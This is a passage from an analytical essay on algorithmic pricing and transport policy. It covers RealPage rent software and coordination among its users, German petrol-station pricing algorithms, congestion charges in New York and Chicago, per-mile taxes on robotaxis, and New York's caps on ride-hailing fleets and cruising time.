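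The test relies on the fact that rent is the landlord's cost plus a markup. Using data from ten cities, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters choose among buildings. From these estimates they calculated the markup landlords would add if each maximized its own profit, and the larger markup they would add if users of the same software maximized their profits together. Subtracting each markup from actual rents gives two sets of implied costs.

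They then checked the implied costs against facts that should affect markups but not costs, such as the number of similar apartments nearby. Suppose a building has several close competitors that use the same software. Competition would keep its rent low, while coordination would allow a high one. If the rent is high and a researcher wrongly assumes competition, the building will seem to have higher costs because it is near those competitors. But their presence should not affect what the building spends on heating and repairs. The better assumption is the one whose implied costs depend less on nearby competitors.

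The test favored coordination over competition among users of the same software, especially RealPage's, but was inconclusive for users of different software. This pattern suggests that the coordination comes from sharing a vendor. If independent algorithms were learning to punish price cuts, coordination might also appear between users of different programs, though the inconclusive result doesn't rule that out.

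The test only picks the better of two models, and both could be wrong. Calder-Wang and Kim warn that their result is "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". The rents look as if landlords maximized their profits together, but the result doesn't show that anyone agreed to do so.

The evidence for coordination is better than the evidence for how much it raises rents. In slides presented at the Federal Trade Commission on February 24, 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim put the additional markup at $53 per apartment per month, or about $2.7 billion a year for the 4.2 million apartments that used such software by 2024. Their paper, dated six days earlier, gives $25 a month, or about $1.3 billion a year. The two estimates are 3.7% and 1.7% of the average rent in their ten cities, which was $1,431. Both annual totals also apply a markup from data that end in 2019 to the number of apartments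 in 2024.

These totals leave out tenants whose landlords don't use the software. Calder-Wang and Kim consider $53 a likely lower bound because competitors' prices tend to rise together, as in the two-seller example. The spillover is probably weaker than in that example, where half of a seller's lost sales go to its competitor. They estimate that when a typical building raises its rent, about 79% of the renters it loses move to housing outside the buildings in the model, which leaves about a fifth for all the competing buildings combined.

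The White House Council of Economic Advisers gave a larger estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It put the cost of coordination at $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, as the housing group NLIHC reported in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. This estimate is not independent support, because the council assumed that landlords coordinate and took its figures on renters' behavior from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, according to Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025) in *Investigation of Alleged 'Algorithmic Collusion' In Rental Housing*.

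### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations provide a second test. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German stations around 2017, when pricing software became widely available there. Stations don't announce that they have bought such software, so the researchers counted a station as a user if at least two of four measures of its pricing behavior changed abruptly within four weeks, as Competition Policy International explains. About 20% of stations met this standard, mostly in the summer of 2017, which fits the vendors' advertising.

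A station might adopt software because its market is changing, so Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station. In a working-paper version, they found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with two competing stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did.

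If the software only predicted demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too, so the result suggests that it changed how stations competed. A single adopter had no effect, which matches the two-seller example, where a seller loses money if it alone charges 1. This is also evidence against a large spillover from one adopter to a competitor, at least in markets this small.

The study doesn't show how the software raised margins. Two algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, but Brown and MacKay point out that margins could also rise without collusion if both stations commit to responding automatically to each other's prices. The study also measures adoption indirectly, by abrupt changes in a station's pricing habits, which a new manager might cause too.

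### Evidence against a large effect on rents

The US Justice Department settled its case against RealPage before any court decided whether the software had raised rents, so the answer still depends on studies like these. RealPage denies the allegations. It says landlords set their own rents, do not have to follow its recommendations, and see other landlords' private data only in aggregate.

Majidzadeh and colleagues, then students at Berkeley, used a merger to look for coordination. In December 2017 RealPage bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO). The merger left ownership of the buildings unchanged, but many more competing landlords now had the same vendor. The students reasoned that if a common vendor raises rents, rents should have risen most where the merger added many buildings to RealPage's share.

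Majidzadeh and colleagues compared six metropolitan areas where this happened with combinations of other cities that had followed similar trends before the merger. Only Phoenix showed a significant increase in all three versions of the analysis. Atlanta and Dallas did not, although RealPage's share was even higher there. Much of the post-merger data came from the pandemic, so two versions replaced rents from that period with forecasts of what they would have been without it. The third version, which stopped at the end of 2019, also gave mixed results.

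Calder-Wang and Kim chose not to use the merger because RealPage kept the two products separate, and neither LRO nor YieldStar had access to the other's database. If coordination works through shared data or a shared program, a change of owner alone would not increase it. Majidzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their result counts against the idea that common ownership of the software is enough to raise rents, but it provides little evidence about coordination among the users of each product.

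They also found that buildings likely to use RealPage charged $0.23 more per square foot each month than similar buildings. That would be $207 a month for a 900-square-foot apartment, about four times Calder-Wang and Kim's higher estimate. Better finishes or locations that the data don't capture probably account for much of the difference.

A more theoretical objection is that landlords have little to gain from coordination because their buildings are nearly full. Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, note that average occupancy in the United States was 94.3% in February 2026. Coordination is profitable because it stops competitors from taking the tenants of a landlord who raises the rent. Competitors with no empty apartments can't take those tenants anyway, so each landlord can charge a high rent without coordinating. Two of the researchers have consulted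 on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

This seems right for a building with no vacancies, but average occupancy is 94.3%. If a landlord with 1,000 apartments raises the rent and 1% of the tenants want to leave, a neighbor of the same size with average occupancy has 57 empty apartments for those 10 households. Landlords compete mostly for the people who are moving at a given time, and a vacancy rate of 5.7% gives those people a good deal of choice.

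Doane and colleagues also argue that the effect on rents is small, contrasting the 1.5% in an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study with the 28% in Germany. But the German figure is a rise in petrol stations' margins, not in prices. If a hypothetical station earns 10 cents on a liter that sells for €1.50, a 28% higher margin adds 2.8 cents, or 1.9% of the price, which is about the same size as the effect on rents. Even the lower estimate of the rent increase, $25 a month, costs a tenant $300 a year.

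Shared data might also lower rents. In Doane and colleagues' model, landlords who can see one another's vacancies compete harder whenever competitors have apartments to fill, which lowers average rents. This result assumes that landlords use the information to compete, but Calder-Wang and Kim's test suggests that users of the same software do not.

### What responsive prices are worth

The software has real benefits, and any account of its effects has to include them. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, lists several that its defenders claim, including lower rents in downturns and less waste. Calder-Wang and Kim's results for the recession support the claim about lower rents. Surge pricing in ride-hailing has a similar benefit because it keeps some cars free for nearby riders.

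Lower prices spread to competitors just as higher ones do. If software cuts one seller's price by 0.1 in the two-seller example, the other seller's best reply falls by 0.025. So in a recession, tenants in buildings without the software probably also gain a little from its price cuts.

Fisher notes that better forecasts can even undermine a cartel. In the example, a seller that cuts its price from 1 to 0.75 gains 0.063 and then loses 0.111 over two periods of punishment. If its software correctly predicts a month in which demand doubles, the gain doubles to 0.125 and exceeds the loss. Doane and colleagues add that landlords sometimes keep an apartment empty in the hope of a better offer, but have less reason to do so when they can predict demand.

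If the software raises occupancy by one percentage point in a downturn, it fills 42,000 more of the 4.2 million apartments. At the average monthly rent of $1,431, minus $300 for wear and upkeep, this creates about $570 million of value a year. That is less than either estimate of the additional markup, but the figures are not directly comparable. Most of the markup is a transfer, and the waste lies only in the apartments that coordination leaves empty. The net effect on society therefore depends on whether the software fills more apartments by reacting quickly than it empties by keeping rents up. For tenants, the software looks considerably worse because they also pay the transfer.

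The software's benefits and harm may come from different parts of it. A landlord can see falling demand in its own vacancies, and RealPage says its product prioritizes a building's own data over competitors' rents. If so, landlords could give up competitors' private data and still keep most of the benefit of responsive prices.

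## Charging for congestion and for ride-hailing trips

A dispatch program treats a city's charge as another cost, like electricity or cleaning, and selects the plan that earns the most after costs. How a fleet's driving changes therefore depends on what the city charges for, such as entering a zone, carrying a passenger, driving a mile or driving a mile empty.

Suppose the empty car that delays other drivers by $2 worth of time drives four miles on its way downtown. If the city charges 50 cents a mile, the operator pays $2 and sends the car only when the trip adds more than $2 to expected profit before the charge, which is the right rule. A daily fee for entering downtown wouldn't achieve this, because the operator would pay nothing extra for a second visit that day.

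The table compares four charges for a robotaxi that gives 20 rides of 3.6 miles each per day inside a charging zone. The two empty-mile figures are Waymo's averages per trip in California in August 2023 and at the end of 2025. The entry and trip rates match New York's, but the mileage rates are invented.

| What the city charges for | Cost per day, 5.1 empty miles per trip | Cost per day, 2.8 empty miles per trip | Cost of one more trip, 2.8 empty miles |
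|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the zone, $9 a day | $9 | $9 | $0 |
| Each trip, $1.50 | $30 | $30 | $1.50 |
| Every mile, $0.25 | $43.50 | $32 | $1.60 |
| Every empty mile, $0.25 | $25.50 | $14 | $0.70 |

Under either mileage charge, cutting empty miles from 5.1 to 2.8 saves the operator about $0.58 per trip. Under a per-entry or per-trip charge, it saves nothing in charges. An operator that pays per entry does best to bring fewer cars into the zone and keep each one busy there longer. One that pays per trip can raise fares or favor long rides, but it has no new reason to shorten the drive to the pickup.

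A charge has no effect on a program whose objective leaves out money. A navigation app that minimizes only travel time, for example, recommends the same route with or without a toll, so the driver has to weigh the toll against the time saved.

### New York's toll

Since January 5, 2025, car drivers have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours (5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends). Taxi passengers pay $0.75 for each trip that touches the zone, and ride-hailing passengers pay $1.50, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* (2025).

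*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimates that New York's toll raised speeds in the zone by 11%. The study used Google Maps data and a generalized synthetic control, which combines traffic records from other cities to estimate what would have happened in New York without the toll. Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads that drivers use to reach it. The toll had little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of pedestrians.

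The first version of the study, from March 2025, put the increase at 15%, but it covered less than two months of the toll. The comparison cities in that version were Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore.

Five of the eight researchers list Google Research as an affiliation, and the speeds come from Google's app, so evidence from another source is useful. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) used about 1.6 million emergency medical calls to measure how the difference in ambulance travel times between the two sides of 60th Street changed when the toll began. Near the boundary, passenger traffic fell by about 21%, and ambulances' total travel time fell by 63–70 seconds, or 5–6%.

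At about the time the toll began, the fire department started requiring crews to use the nearest hospital, which could also have shortened their trips. A simple before-and-after comparison would combine the effects of the two changes, but comparing ambulances on either side of 60th Street isolates the effect of the toll. That comparison may understate the benefit, because the results of Cook and colleagues suggest that the toll also sped up traffic just north of the boundary, which would have helped ambulances there too.

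Cook and colleagues attribute the size of the speed gains to how steeply delay rises on crowded roads. Delay also rises this way in the planners' formula, where removing 5% of the cars raises speeds by 4.6% on a road carrying 120% of its capacity but by only 0.2% on a road at half of capacity. In New York, the toll changed traffic on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel by similar amounts, but speeds rose by 5 miles an hour more on the bridge, where even a few cars made a large difference. The same toll should raise speeds less in a city where delay rises more gradually with traffic, even if traffic there is just as slow.

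### Gains on trips that pay nothing

Trips that never enter the zone account for most of the time drivers save. The draft slides *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* give daily totals for the whole metropolitan area. These totals are based on a value of $40 per hour and exclude any benefits from the revenue.

| Trips | Number per day | Average time saved | Average charge | Net gain per day |
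|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cars, charged | 274,000 | 2.8 minutes | $7.90 | −$1.7 million |
| Private cars, not charged | 27.3 million | 12 seconds | $0 | $3.6 million |
| Taxis and ride-hailing, charged | 319,000 | 1.9 minutes | $1 | $0.11 million |
| Taxis and ride-hailing, not charged | 381,000 | 14 seconds | $0 | $0.06 million |

Uncharged trips account for 88% of the hours that private drivers save. Small savings from a toll should count if small delays caused by a fleet do. Few people would notice a saving of 12 seconds, and one could object to valuing it at the full hourly rate, but the same objection would apply to the harm from a robotaxi that delays a hundred drivers by two seconds each.

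The average driver who pays the toll saves time worth less than $2, but the driver's net loss is probably smaller than an average payment of $7.90 would imply. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, calculated from official figures for the first 27 days that car drivers paid an average of $4.57 per entry, because of discounts, exemptions and lower rates at night. At that price, the drivers who pay lose about $0.7 million a day, compared with $1.7 million at $7.90. The toll is also a transfer from drivers to the transit authority.

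Taken together, passengers in taxis and ride-hailing cars gain slightly because their charge is so low. The slides assume that fares otherwise stayed the same and don't separate the two services. If passengers of both save the same 1.9 minutes, worth $1.29, then a taxi passenger who pays $0.75 gains 54 cents and a ride-hailing passenger who pays $1.50 loses 21 cents.

### How little ride-hailing pays in New York

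The board that recommended New York's rates divided the daily toll for a car by the average number of trips that a taxi or ride-hailing car makes in the zone each day. Taxis averaged 12 trips and ride-hailing cars 6, which gives charges of $0.75 and $1.50 per trip. Each vehicle therefore brings in about $9 a day, the same as a commuter's car, even though a taxi may circulate all day while the commuter's car drives in, parks and drives out again.

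Ostrovsky and Yang argue that the charge should depend on how much congestion a vehicle causes. A commuter in effect pays $4.50 for each of two trips. Taxis and ride-hailing cars are empty about half the time, so each paid trip comes with roughly one empty trip, and equal treatment would require a charge of $9 per paid trip. Their passengers pay less than that, but the gap is somewhat smaller than it would be with the toll alone, because they also pay an older state surcharge of $2.50 or $2.75. A ride-hailing passenger pays $4.25 in total, including the surcharge.

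Ostrovsky and Yang assume that a 1% increase in the cost of a trip reduces the number of trips by 0.6%. On that assumption, the present toll cuts car entries by 8%, but the $1.50 charge cuts ride-hailing trips by only about 2%. Raising that charge to $9 would cut ride-hailing trips by about 11%. New York charges private cars much more heavily than taxis and ride-hailing, even though private cars make up only about 35% of traffic in the zone and taxis and ride-hailing make up 52%.

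For this reason, Ostrovsky and Yang expected the toll to have little effect on traffic inside the zone. The 11% increase in speeds counts against that forecast, though not against their argument that the rates are unequal. They also had workers film traffic on Fifth Avenue. Private cars fell from 27% of vehicles in December 2024 to 19% in February 2025, while the share of taxis and ride-hailing cars rose. This shift fits their argument, but each figure comes from one hour on one day.

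They would also rather charge by distance. A flat $6.50 charge would cut taxi trips of between half a mile and a mile by 19%, and trips of 2.5 to 3 miles by 13%. An equivalent charge per mile would cut the shorter trips by only 9% and the longer ones by 16%. It would raise about the same revenue and reduce the total distance driven with passengers by more.

Even this charge doesn't reward better dispatching, because it applies to miles with a passenger, at a rate that assumes one empty mile for each passenger mile. A company that halved its empty driving would owe the same amount. To reward it, the city would have to measure the empty miles and bill for them.

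### Chicago's tax on ride-hailing

Chicago took nearly the opposite approach to New York's. In January 2020 it raised its tax on ride-hailing trips, which had been a flat $0.72, and exempted taxis and private cars. On weekdays between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., the new tax on a trip to or from downtown was $3.00 for a solo ride and $1.25 for a shared one. Elsewhere in the city, it was $1.25 for a solo ride and $0.65 for a shared one.

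Leccese (2025), in *The Effects of Targeted Platform Taxes*, compared the weeks around the change with the same weeks a year earlier, ending the comparison in February 2020 to avoid the pandemic. The price of riding alone downtown rose from about $19.20 to $21.50, slightly more than the added tax. Pass-through, the share of a tax that buyers pay through higher prices, averaged 104% downtown and 124% elsewhere. Both margins of error include 100%, so the safe conclusion is that riders bore essentially all of the tax.

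In a competitive market, sellers usually absorb part of a tax, and Leccese calculates that they would have passed on less than 83% of this one. One possible reason pass-through was higher is that a ride-hailing company has to attract drivers as well as riders. When the tax puts off riders, drivers earn less and some stop working, so rides become scarcer and prices rise again. Outside downtown, the price of a shared ride went up by about $0.22 even though the tax on it had fallen by $0.07. The data do not identify drivers, so Leccese couldn't test this explanation directly. He also suggests that companies may have raised prices to show regulators that riders pay for such taxes.

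A robotaxi operator can withdraw cars that a tax makes unprofitable, even though it has no drivers who might log off. The remaining riders will then wait longer or pay more.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion*, also compared the winter of the tax with the previous one. They found a similar change in trips but a much smaller change in traffic:

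| Effect downtown | Leccese | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trips alone | −10.6% | −14.7% |
| Trips by people willing to share | +25.6% (shared trips) | +30.3% |
| Speed | +8.4% within the Loop | +0.8%, not statistically significant |

The increase in sharing is large in percentage terms, but few people shared to begin with. Total ride-hailing trips downtown fell by 10.6% in the study by Liang and colleagues. In both studies, the tax affected some trips more than others. Liang and colleagues found that short trips fell the most, as one would expect when the tax does not depend on distance. Leccese found a shift to shared rides only downtown, where the saving from sharing was largest. He found no significant increase in taxi rides, even though taxis were exempt from the tax.

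The two speed estimates come from different vehicles on different streets. Leccese used ride-hailing trips and found the largest effect for trips that began and ended in the Loop, Chicago's central business district. Liang and colleagues used the positions of city buses on 59 stretches of road across a wider downtown area.

The bus data look more reliable than the trip records. In Leccese's estimates, even before the tax began, trips within the Loop were about half as fast in the winter of 2019–20 as a year earlier. Downtown bus speeds barely changed between the same two periods, averaging 19.5 miles an hour in one and 19.4 in the other. Traffic is unlikely to have slowed by half without affecting the buses, so something about the Loop trip records may have changed between the two winters. If it did, the previous winter is a poor basis for estimating what would have happened there without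 the tax.

Even by Leccese's larger estimate, riders within the Loop saved only about 51 seconds per trip, which he values at $0.19, while people riding alone paid roughly $2.30 more. This comparison leaves out any time other road users saved, which he couldn't measure.

### Why a toll on all traffic does more

Both studies suggest that a tax on one fleet can greatly change the fleet's business without changing traffic much. Part of the reason is that one fleet may make up only a small share of traffic. Suppose ride-hailing makes up a tenth of the cars on a road that carries 120% of its capacity. A tax that removes a tenth of the ride-hailing cars cuts traffic by 1% and, by the planners' formula, raises speeds by 0.9%. A toll on everyone that removes 8% of all cars raises speeds by 7.2%.

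The tax also makes untaxed cars more attractive. Some people who stopped using Uber in Chicago probably took a train, but others may have driven, and a private car delays the traffic behind it just as much as an Uber does. Drivers who had been avoiding downtown can take the space that ride-hailing cars leave, much as they do when a fleet holds back its own cars. A toll on all traffic discourages these drivers too.

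Leccese concludes that Chicago would do better to charge taxis and private cars as well. His result and New York's both support this, but the cities are not fully comparable. New York's roads were more crowded, its toll on cars was higher, and its toll zone has an unusually dense transit network. Some of the difference in results would probably remain even if Chicago copied New York's toll.

### Who pays and who stops traveling

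*How Does Ride-Hailing Congestion Pricing Shape Digital Access and Transportation Equity?* found that the tax reduced demand in low-income areas by 11.5% more than in high-income areas. But before the tax, the environmental group NRDC had predicted in *Chicago to Tackle Congestion and Transportation Inequity* that high-income residents would bear much of the cost, because people who ride alone downtown would face the biggest increases.

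A tax on trips can raise most of its money from richer people and still deter more trips by poorer people. Suppose 100 richer and 100 poorer people each take one trip a day, and a $3 tax leaves 95 of the richer and 80 of the poorer still riding. The richer group pays $285 a day and the poorer group $240, but the poorer group gives up 20 trips and the richer group only 5. A city that counts only who pays the tax will overlook the harm to people who stopped traveling to avoid it.

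Some riders in low-income areas still traveled but switched to shared rides, or took regular rides just outside the hours when the higher tax applied. The tax was meant to encourage these changes, so they are a success for the city, but they leave riders with a slower trip or an inconvenient departure time. According to the same study, these areas contribute less to congestion in the first place.

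London's charge on cars entering the center had a similar effect. Craik and Balakrishnan found that as the charge rose, high-income travelers made fewer charged trips but no fewer trips to Central London overall, so they seem to have switched to other ways of getting there. Low-income travelers made far fewer trips by both charged and uncharged modes, which suggests that many of them stopped going.

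In New York, the gains in speed look fairly even across neighborhoods. In the March 2025 version of their study, Cook and colleagues found no significant difference between neighborhoods with different incomes. But because the charge on taxis is low, some travelers pay much more than others. Ostrovsky and Yang point out that under the rates planned for 2031, a nurse driving in from Queens would pay six times as much per trip as a business traveler taking a taxi from LaGuardia Airport.

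The city can offset some of this through how it spends the revenue. Chicago said in 2019 that it would spend part of the money from its tax on more reliable buses, which would help people who had stopped using ride-hailing. Ostrovsky and Yang suggest compensating the owners of taxi licenses with fixed annual payments instead of exempting taxis from a higher charge. A fixed payment makes up for the lost income without reducing the cost of any trip in the zone, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to drive less.

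Chicago's more recent changes look less like a congestion policy. In January 2025 the city lowered its downtown surcharge on people riding alone from $1.75 to $1.50, and the surcharge now applies from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, according to the City of Chicago's *Transportation Network Provider (TNP) Trip Taxes & Fees*. A year later the city replaced the downtown zone with two congestion zones, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Including the other charges on Uber's list for customers, someone riding alone in these zones pays $2.75 in city fees. That is 25 cents less than in 2020, but it applies over a larger area.

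According to the Chicago Maroon's *Chicago expands rideshare congestion zone fee to include Hyde Park*, the expansion was part of the city's 2026 budget and followed the council's rejection of a tax on corporate employment. Joe Schwieterman, a transportation professor at DePaul University, told CBS News that he doesn't expect the wider zone to reduce traffic, and noted that the fee applies until 10 p.m., when there is little congestion. His doubt seems justified. The correct charge on a nearly empty road is close to zero, and the evidence from 2020 suggests that even a large tax increase had little effect on speeds.

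### Charging robotaxis by the mile

Some laws and proposals for robotaxis charge by the ride, and others charge by the mile. Fisher Phillips' *Rise of the Robot Tax?* (2018) explains that a 2018 California law allows San Francisco to tax each driverless ride that begins in the city. Under such a tax, the operator owes the same amount whether the car drove half a mile or five miles to reach the passenger.

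The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would tax commercial operators of driverless cars 15 cents per mile. The tax is meant to deter empty cars from circling in search of riders, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026), which described the bill as still under consideration in July 2026. Oregon lawmakers debated a bill in February 2026 that required no new fees but would let cities create them, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote* (2026).

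At 15 cents a mile, the drop in Waymo's empty driving from 5.1 to 2.8 miles per trip would have saved the company about 35 cents per trip. But much of what an operator would owe in Washington might not depend on empty miles. The city already taxes ride-hailing revenue at 6%, and Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the bill is unclear on whether robotaxis would pay this tax as well as the mileage tax. If they paid both, a 5-mile ride with a $15 fare and 2.8 empty miles would cost the operator 90 cents in revenue tax, 75 cents for the ride itself and 42 cents for the empty driving, which is the only part that better dispatching would reduce.

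The charge could still stop some circling. Millard-Ball estimates that in San Francisco, a driverless car circling at 8.7 miles an hour costs $1.98 an hour to run, while paid parking costs $2.94. A tax of 15 cents a mile would add $1.31 an hour, making parking cheaper. But in the gridlock he simulated, cars crawl at 1.2 miles an hour and cover so few miles that the tax would add only 18 cents to an hourly running cost of $0.48. Circling would remain far cheaper than parking where it does the most harm. A charge for each minute on a congested street would avoid this problem. Neither charge would stop cars from waiting at free curbs, which is what Westchester residents complained about.

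A single rate per mile also doesn't vary with how busy the road is. Suppose the 10-minute road in the planners' formula is four miles long and an hour of people's time is worth $20. At capacity, one more car causes $2 of delay, or 50 cents a mile. At half of capacity, it causes about 3 cents of delay a mile. A tax of 15 cents a mile is therefore much too low for a rush-hour trip downtown and too high for a late-night trip through the same streets. With that tax, the operator of the empty car in the opening example would pay 60 cents for its four miles and still send it for an extra profit of $1, despite the $2 of delay.

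Another argument for a uniform rate is that robotaxis use roads without helping to pay for them. They run on electricity, so their operators pay no gas tax. Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* estimates that Waymo's California cars each drove about 46,675 miles in 2025, assuming the whole fleet of 1,429 was in service. At 15 cents a mile, each car would owe about $7,000 a year, including some $3,100 for empty miles. Road wear doesn't depend much on the time of day, so a flat rate is better suited to paying for roads than to reducing congestion. To address both, a city could add a higher rate at busy times and places.

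A car delays other people equally whether or not it carries a passenger, so in principle an operator should pay the same rate for every mile. But if private cars pay nothing, charging for miles with a passenger raises the fare and pushes some riders into their own cars, which take up the same road space for free. A charge on empty miles alone also raises the cost of a trip, but the operator can reduce that cost by dispatching its cars better. Where a city can't toll all traffic, charging a fleet only for its empty miles may therefore be better.

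California would need little new information to charge robotaxi companies for empty miles, because they already report to the state how many miles they drive with and without passengers. To charge more at rush hour, the state would also need to know when and where each empty mile was driven, which the operators' dispatch programs already record.

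## Limits on fleet size, empty driving and routes

When a rule limits a fleet, the dispatch program picks the most profitable plan the rule allows. The rule's effect depends on which quantity it restricts, because the operator can still change everything else. New York City has the most experience with such rules. It has capped the number of ride-hailing cars, tried to cap the time they spend empty, and tied drivers' pay to the share of time they have a passenger.

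### New York's cap on licenses

New York City Council's *Local Law 147 of 2018* (2018) froze new for-hire vehicle licenses for a year, starting in August 2018, and let the Taxi and Limousine Commission, the city's regulator, control the number of vehicles after that. For-hire vehicles include Uber and Lyft cars but not yellow taxis. According to a report by the City of New York, the companies had saturated the market with cars to shorten waits and attract riders, and drivers were spending more than 40% of their working time without a passenger. This would be expected if the companies tried to reduce riders' waits without considering the delay their cars cause other people.

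The freeze is still in place, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. The commission removed another exception, for electric cars, in June 2021, according to the City of New York. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026) lists 103,618 licensed vehicles, 14% fewer than in August 2019. Trips rose by 4.6% between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of vehicles fell by about 2% over roughly the same period. Trips per vehicle therefore rose by about 6%, to around 7.5 a day.

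Using each car more is the easiest way to comply with a cap on cars, and it is partly what a city would want. The cap stops a company that needs more capacity from adding cars and letting them wait. Since no additional car can earn the fares lost while a car is empty, the company has a reason to shorten the gaps between rides, which New York's per-trip charge does not give it.

Operators object that caps make riders wait longer, and the need to keep some cars idle partly supports this objection. The invented district with 100 cars can serve at most about 250 trips an hour. If 300 people an hour want a ride, the company has to raise fares or turn some away, because accepting everyone would use up the idle cars and start a wild goose chase. In New York, the average wait rose from 4.8 minutes in January 2025 to 5.4 a year later, but it has stayed between 4.5 and 6.6 minutes since 2018. The review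 gives no figures for fares, so it would not show a shortage that companies managed by raising prices.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the cap. The pandemic and the congestion toll also changed how people travel, and the commission doesn't estimate how many cars there would be without the freeze.

The cap also doesn't control where the cars go. Uber and Lyft trips starting in Manhattan fell by 6.1% between January 2025 and January 2026, while those starting in every other borough rose by at least 7%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean less congestion in Manhattan, because a taxi delays the cars behind it as much as an Uber does, and Uber had been forwarding more of its requests to yellow taxis, including over 800,000 in Manhattan in the most recent month on record. The commission thinks this may explain more of the drop than the toll does. In the toll zone, ride-hailing trips fell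 by 4.5% in the first nine months of 2025 and taxi trips rose by 17%, so the combined total grew by 1.4%.

Scarce licenses are also worth money to whoever holds them. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) found that the cap had expanded the market for short-term rentals of licensed cars. Drivers who rent a gasoline car spend about $1.03 a mile, while those who own one spend $0.75. Some of the difference pays for maintenance and other services, but some may be the price of access to a license.

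Uber sued to overturn the law and lost. In *Zehn-NY LLC v City of New York* (2019), the Supreme Court of New York County, a trial court, rejected the argument that the power to regulate for-hire vehicles doesn't include the power to cap them.

### What a fleet cap would do to a robotaxi operator

A cap on the number of cars restricts robotaxis less than cars with human drivers. Nearly all of New York's ride-hailing drivers work less than 12 hours a day, whereas a robotaxi needs to stop only for charging, cleaning and repairs. Under a cap of 1,000 cars, human-driven cars running 10 hours a day would produce 10,000 vehicle-hours of traffic, and robotaxis running 18 hours a day would produce 18,000. A limit on vehicle-hours in busy areas would treat the two alike.

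Li and Zardini (2026), in *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, modeled a limit of this kind. Their operator chooses which Manhattan roads to equip for driverless cars and which riders to carry, so as to maximize

$$\sum_e \beta_e y_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e T_e y_e \le R$$

Here $y_e$ is the number of passenger trips that use road segment $e$ in a day, $\beta_e$ is the profit from each such trip, $T_e$ is the time to drive the segment, and $R$ is the vehicle-hours the fleet has available. The operator also has a budget for equipping roads, and each road has a maximum capacity.

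Li and Zardini solved the model with Manhattan trip records from May 2024, about 200,000 trips a day. When the fleet was small, a larger road budget hardly increased profit, because the operator had too few cars to use the extra roads. Adding cars also hardly increased profit when the road budget was small. When both were large, profit leveled off once the roads were full. They conclude that a city can limit an operator's profit by capping its fleet.

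The bound is unsurprising, since taking options away from an operator can't raise its maximum profit. The more useful result is that a cap matters only when cars are the scarce resource, so a cap above the number of cars a city's roads can hold changes nothing. The model doesn't show how much delay a cap prevents, because its travel times stay the same however many cars use a road. It also leaves out empty driving, so $R$ counts only hours with a passenger. One case allows 16,000 of these hours a day. If each car works 16 hours a day and has a passenger for half of them, that takes 2,000 cars, compared with 1,000 if the cars always had a passenger.

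### The limit on cruising in Manhattan

In 2019 New York tried to limit empty driving directly. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2019) defined cruising as all the time a car is available for requests without carrying a passenger, including the drive to a pickup. In Manhattan south of 96th Street, ride-hailing drivers spent 41% of their time cruising, or 13 minutes per trip. They spent about 5.5 of those minutes driving to the pickup and the rest waiting, often double-parked or on the move. The rule would have capped each company's daytime and evening share of cruising time at 36% from February 2020 and at 31% from that August.

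If cruising takes 13 minutes per trip and makes up 41% of a driver's time, the driver has a passenger for about 18.7 minutes per trip. To reach 31%, a company would have had to cut cruising to 8.4 minutes. If the pickup drive still took 5.5 of those minutes, the wait would have had to fall from 7.5 minutes to 2.9.

But pickup drives get longer when fewer cars are idle. Suppose, as in the invented district, that pickup time doubles when the number of idle cars falls to a quarter of what it was. With the same number of trips, cruising time is then lowest when drivers wait 3.8 minutes and drive 7.7 minutes to the pickup. Those 11.5 minutes per trip are 38% of drivers' time, so a company could not have met either limit just by keeping fewer idle cars. The calculation is rough, and companies have other legitimate methods, such as assigning a driver's next rider before the current ride ends or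 getting more people to share rides.

Companies could also have lowered their cruising share in ways that would have done little for traffic. They could have kept waiting cars just north of 96th Street, where the cars' time didn't count. They could also have favored long rides, or even slow routes, because every minute in a jam with a passenger on board lowers the share.

The fine was $350 for each 100 hours over the limit, or $3.50 an hour. The planners' formula implies that an hour of driving on a road at capacity causes about $10 of delay to others, if their time is worth $20 an hour. The fine for a small violation would therefore have worked like a low charge, which a company might have chosen to pay. The main deterrent was that the commission could seek to suspend or revoke the license of a company that exceeded the limit by more than 10%.

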